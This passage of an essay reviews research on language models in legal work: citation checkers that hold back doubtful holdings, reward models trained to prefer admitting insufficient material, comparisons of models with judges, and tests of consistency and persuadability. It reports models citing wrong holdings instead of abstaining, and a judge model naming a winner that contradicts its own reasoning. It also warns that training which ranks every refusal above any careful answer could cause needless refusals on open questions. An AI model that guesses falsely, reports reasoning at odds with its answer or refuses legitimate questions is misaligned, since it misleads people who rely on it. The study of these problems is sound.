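- Veto: accept the generative model's answer unless the decision model thinks "none" is too likely.
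- Decision model first: call the generative model only when the decision model is unsure, mainly to save money.

Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4 per cent of all items. Requiring pplx-decider to agree cut this to 9.4 per cent and raised the cost by about 1 per cent. The same requirement cut GLM 5.3 Flash's rate to 12.8 per cent, lower than Gemini's alone, at about a ninth of the cost.

The drawback of the gate is more work for people. With it, 12.7 per cent of items went to a person even though the right holding was available, up from 3 per cent for Gemini alone. Demir reports that the share of correct answers fell only from 78.5 to 78.0 per cent, but that is because sending an item to a person counts as correct whenever no holding was right. If those items are included, the gate must leave the lawyer without a citation on at least a third of all items, compared with under a quarter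 for Gemini alone.

The best policy depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. If they are equally bad, a decision model alone does nearly as well as any combination. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, some combination is best for every pair of models Demir tried. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half the items to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2 per cent or less. Nobody has measured the ratio for legal research, and it must vary. A litigant without a lawyer may have nobody to check the items.

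Small firms may also want a checker that keeps client material on their own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B to copy Jev's probabilities, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and made it nearly as accurate and cautious as Jev. Training it on the correct answers instead made it more accurate, but more likely to choose a wrong holding when none was right.

All the generative models were small or cheap, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The test also covers only one kind of gap. In every item, a real court had cited an earlier case for a holding, and Demir had removed that holding. This closely simulates a search that misses the right case, but not a question that no court has answered.

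### Rewarding models for admitting it

Demir suspects that generative models guess because developers train and grade them in ways that reward answering. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tried to change what the training rewards. A reward model scores other models' answers so that training can favour answers that score well. Existing reward models tend to give higher scores to helpful, fluent answers, whether or not the documents support them.

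Franzone and colleagues started from 100 expert questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with the passage that answers it. They placed that passage among nine irrelevant ones, or removed it and everything else on the same topic and supplied ten irrelevant passages. Four language models answered every question from these materials, and another model labelled the answers. When the key passage was missing, a response saying so always ranked above an attempted answer.

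Before training, the small model Ministral-8B preferred the better of two answers in 59 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Training on the legal pairs alone raised this only to 62 per cent. Part of the trouble was that refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so a model can learn to judge by length. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote the training examples to even out the lengths and added general examples from outside law, the score rose to 85 per cent, though the test had only 156 pairs.

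The same approach transferred unevenly to American law. Ministral-8B improved by 16 points on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, but much of that gain came from no longer answering yes to almost everything. It improved by only 4 points on bar exam questions, which is within the margin of error, and two larger models gained little on either test. Neither test gave credit for abstaining, so there is no evidence yet that the caution itself transfers. Franzone and colleagues also measured only how well models judge answers, not whether they write better ones.

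As in Demir's test, the answers existed and someone had removed them, so it is correct to say that the material is insufficient. The same training could do harm when no court has decided the question, because it ranks every refusal above every attempt, including a careful one. The nanny would be safer with a refusal than with a false statement that only relatives can claim. But she would still not know that the question is open, which decisions come closest, or what she could argue from them.

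## How models decide whole cases

A judge has to decide who wins even when no precedent settles the case, so researchers have also given models complete cases to decide. Models often do much better on these than on the separate steps of the reasoning. GPT-5 found all the significant distinctions in only 23 per cent of pairs of trade-secret cases, yet it correctly decided every version of a choice-of-law problem that federal judges got right only about half the time. The tests of separate steps may have been artificial and made the models look less capable than they are, or the whole cases may not have required those steps.

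### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on the real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić. As chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, Perišić had given substantial support to the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether such support is enough for guilt or whether the defendant must have "specifically directed" it towards the crimes.

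Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received an earlier decision in which the international tribunal required specific direction, which pointed towards overturning the conviction. The other half received one in which the tribunal did not require it, which pointed towards upholding the conviction. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal, differences that have no legal bearing on guilt.

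The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. Law students who later took part in the same experiment were more likely than the judges to follow the precedent and were less influenced by sympathy.

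In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to GPT-4o. It followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, much as the students had, and most of the other models they tried did the same. Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a federal judge made no real difference.

This comparison may be unfair to the judges. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been applying the law correctly. The defendant's character also affected the judges' decisions, which is harder to excuse.

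### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case closer to their ordinary work than a war-crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and the court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. They received a previous judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of every source the memoranda cited.

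The answer depended on which state's court heard the case. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The supplied authorities indicated that this was the state where both people lived.

| Court sits in | Accident in | Both people live in | Correct law | Parker receives |
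|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of these four versions came in two forms, one with a more sympathetic plaintiff and one with a more sympathetic defendant. The two forms differed in details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, and whether they were caring for a sick aunt.

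The judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested language models on the same problem, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. Only some older models without reasoning training did worse than the judges, and only slightly. The original study had been public for several years, so the newer models may have been trained on it, but they would still have needed to match the right answer to each version of the problem.

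The judges could have scored about 52 per cent by all following the same recognised rule, so the score doesn't show that they decided at random. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary also called *Law Matters*, report that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to apply the place-of-accident rule instead. If every judge had applied that rule in both states, about half would have been right.

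Posner and Saran also note that South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who chose the other state was not necessarily ignoring the law. The judges were still much less consistent than GPT-5 on a problem with a fairly clear answer. Anyone who argues that models are too unreliable to decide cases has to consider how unreliable the judges were.

### Why a supplied rule does not test synthesis

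A reader of the materials can reduce the choice-of-law problem to two instructions, which are to apply the law of the place of the accident in Wyoming and the law of the shared home in South Dakota. A program a few lines long could follow them and score 100 per cent.

Finding the instructions takes some legal skill, especially in South Dakota, because the words "most significant relationship" don't mention anyone's home. A reader has to learn from the supplied authorities that the shared home matters most, while one side argues for the other state in its memorandum. But Klerman and Spamann had already chosen the authorities to support one answer in each version, so the reader didn't have to decide which cases belonged together or invent a rule that no source had stated.

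The war-crimes experiment left out even more, because the tribunal's real decisions conflicted. In 2004 its appeal judges treated specific direction as necessary. In 2013 they overturned Perišić's conviction because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, and in 2014 they held in another case that it wasn't necessary. A lawyer advising a general after 2014 would have had to explain that sequence and work out which decision a later court would follow. Spamann and Klöhn gave each judge only one precedent to measure its effect, so their experiment showed that GPT-4o could follow a precedent but not whether it could combine two.

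Cardozo and Bartlett, by contrast, each had to build a rule from the six decisions behind *MacPherson*, and nobody could have checked either judge's answer against a table. Researchers could turn the war-crimes experiment into a modest test of synthesis by giving a model all three of the tribunal's decisions, in no particular order, and asking what the law now requires.

### Questions from contract students

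A Stanford study from June 2026 seems to show models doing well at less mechanical legal work. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that 16 law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind contract law students ask after class or in office hours, then wrote their own answers. They compared answers in pairs without knowing whether an AI system or another professor had written each one. The AI answers won 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and the AI systems did about as well as the best human participant. The professors flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers.

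This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law well, because the people who compared the answers teach the subject. Julian Nyarko, the Stanford professor who led the study, also says that many questions required synthesising complex material and applying it to new situations. A model that could only repeat definitions would probably have done worse.

But textbooks have already combined the main contract cases into rules, and a student who asks about them mostly needs a clear explanation, which a model can give by drawing on what others have written about the cases. The professors were also choosing the better of two explanations, not checking a conclusion against a court's decision. Sarath Sanga, who co-wrote the study, points out that two opposing arguments can both be good. A tutor in 1915 could have given an excellent answer by setting out both Bartlett's and Cardozo's readings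 of the New York cases, but the court had to pick one.

### What formalism could mean

In law, formalism means deciding strictly by the rules, whatever the consequences. The legal realists, who emerged in the early twentieth century, argued that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them. Posner and Saran describe their models as formalists.

That can be seen as a strength, because whether Parker receives $250,000 or $750,000 should not depend on whether she is likeable. Decisions that depend on a judge's sympathies are also harder to predict. The war-crimes judges did not mention the fact that seems to have influenced them in their written reasons, so a defendant who lost for being unpleasant would have found nothing there to challenge on that ground.

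The models may instead be unable to tell when a case calls for an exception. A strict formalist would not have made an exception for the woman in the trust example who borrowed against the gift, but courts have developed much of the law by making such exceptions. Posner and Saran acknowledge that if departures from the formal rules help the law develop and keep public support, a model's formalism endangers the rule of law.

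Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also suggested that models learn the law's "official story" from published opinions, in which judges explain their decisions in formal terms and leave out other motives.

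The experiments can't show which reading is right, because none of the facts they varied gave a court a good reason for an exception. Spamann and his co-authors chose details such as the defendant's remorse or the driver's job because they are legally irrelevant. A judge would have scored 100 per cent on the choice-of-law problem with or without a good sense of when to make exceptions. A better experiment would give some versions of the case a fact that justifies distinguishing the precedent, and other versions a fact that is merely sad. A good judge would respond only to the facts that justify an exception.

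Sometimes there is also no settled answer for a formalist to follow. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises an argument by Eric Alston and William Lehr that applying rules can't settle some kinds of case. Some involve situations that the law was not designed to anticipate, such as new technology. In others the facts are clear, but the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it. In a third group, the judge has to weigh considerations that can't be measured on a common scale. *California v Carney*, the motor home case, belongs at least partly to the first two groups. These difficulties are mostly absent from the choice-of-law problem, because its designers made the vague standard point to one state.

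### Following the law or doing justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing for exceptions. Their six experiments used short scenarios to study the tension between following a legal rule and doing justice in the particular case, and produced about 50,000 decisions. They compared laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

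The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions. When told to decide according to justice, the models disregarded the legal rules.

This supports the less flattering reading of formalism, though part of the rigidity may come from following instructions. The models became somewhat less formalistic when Katz and Zamir prompted them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide rather than decide the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people even then. The change suggests that the models had learned something about how judges bend rules but did not use it by default. A user who doesn't know that a case might call for an exception has no reason to write such a prompt.

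Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. The weak effect of precedents is odd for a formalist, because precedents are part of the law. It also seems to conflict with the war-crimes experiment, in which GPT-4o followed the precedent. The results may differ because the war-crimes precedent answered an open legal question, whereas Katz and Zamir's models already had a rule to apply. If so, the models used precedents to find a rule but not to learn when courts depart from one, and a lawyer needs to do both.

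Balancing also requires judging how much each consideration matters, and Arbel found models less reliable at this than at identifying what matters to ordinary people. The Katz and Zamir experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether late-2026 systems are as rigid.

### Asking the same question twice

Katz and Zamir also found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. But models can be inconsistent when the law is unclear. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose results Posner and Saran summarise, asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win a legal dispute. The models often gave different answers to the same question, in some cases on up to half of the questions, even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero.

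Each dispute was a summary of an American appeal in which at least one judge had dissented. This probably explains why the models were less stable here than in Katz and Zamir's experiments. It also makes the instability less of a fault, since a different panel of judges could have reached a different result.

Still, a court decides an appeal once, and its decision becomes a precedent. A person who asks a chatbot gets one answer and isn't told that asking again might reverse it. The next person with the same problem may get the opposite answer, and neither answer binds anyone. Posner said in his lecture that when a call is close enough to be a coin flip, he wants a human to make it so that people can argue about it.

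Averaging many runs would remove most of this randomness, but it would not show whether the model's usual answer is right. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised 158,388 times on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can receive full compensation. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. Both were very consistent, so the advice a client received would have depended almost entirely on which system they asked.

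### How much the better advocate wins

Judges are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument, but not to side with whichever party has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models handle this tension, using 15 appeals that had divided the judges. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland.

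Suttle and Lillis had four models of differing ability act as advocates and write a total of 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the quality of the arguments makes no difference.

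Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where two advocates face each other n times before that judge and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials. It is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins.

The stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time, averaged over all pairs of advocates, depending on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 as judge, the average was between 59 and 63 per cent. In the most uneven match, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63 per cent of the time with one judge and more than 90 per cent with another.

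A good judge should sometimes favor the stronger advocate, since both sides of these appeals were arguable and a better advocate may raise a point that the other has missed. To test how much this mattered, Suttle and Lillis ran a second version in which the advocates also received a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates had been winning because they found better points, the summary should have let the weaker ones catch up, but it made little difference for most judges. Presentation therefore probably mattered, although a strong advocate can also develop the same point more logically, and a judge ought to give credit for that.

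A low score on this measure isn't necessarily a good sign either. Of the 20 judges, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the smallest gap between the strongest and weakest advocates, but it is a small model and probably not the best at legal reasoning. A model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will look independent because neither sways it. Suttle and Lillis report that their further tests point to this problem in at least some models. They also noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that seemed to favour the other.

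Good lawyers sway human judges too. But these results weaken the hope that a model judge could make cases fairer for people who can't afford a lawyer. Someone who writes their own argument would be at a disadvantage before these judges if the other side used the best available model to write theirs.

### Reasons and results in human-rights cases

A decision can favor the right party for poor reasons, and litigants and later courts need the reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with that of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against states across Europe and whose decisions serve as precedents for later ones. They collected 30 of the court's recent judgments on freedom of expression, and three senior law students rated the model's answers in 22 of the cases.

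The court asks in four steps whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 received the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited, but not their text. The experiment therefore tested only whether the model could apply a well-known structure and weigh the facts, not whether it could read case law.

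Even without guidance, GPT-5.4's answers included 96 per cent of the steps. The students rated how fully the answers dealt with each step, on a scale up to 5, using the court's own reasoning as the standard. The average was 3.95 without guidance and 4.45 when the prompt included an expert's description of the steps. Raina and colleagues still call the reasoning "substantively shallow". Their examples give that judgement some support, but it seems harsher than the students' ratings.

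GPT-5.4 agreed with the court in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, depending on the prompt. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. The model's reasoning was marked about as highly when its prediction was wrong (4.20 on average) as when it was correct (4.27). Neither finding is very strong, because the state won only five cases, too few to show whether the model could identify them, and most marks were so close to the top of the scale that any link with accuracy would have been hard to detect.

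The study's discussion of *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, is more informative. Following the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding should have decided the case against Turkey, but the model moved on to the next steps without reaching a firm conclusion. It had also given weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling even though the country's Constitutional Court had overturned it, a mistake that would matter in any system of precedent. The European court had accepted that the interference was lawful, partly because nobody disputed it, but GPT-5.4's materials left out the parties' submissions and so didn't show that the point was undisputed.

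GPT-5.4's error on the final step is harder to excuse. The European court accepted that loose printouts are riskier than published books, because someone could hide messages among the pages and staff could not reasonably check them all. GPT-5.4 missed this difference. Its training data must have included plenty of text about people smuggling messages into prisons, so the error looks like a failure to apply everyday knowledge rather than a lack of it.
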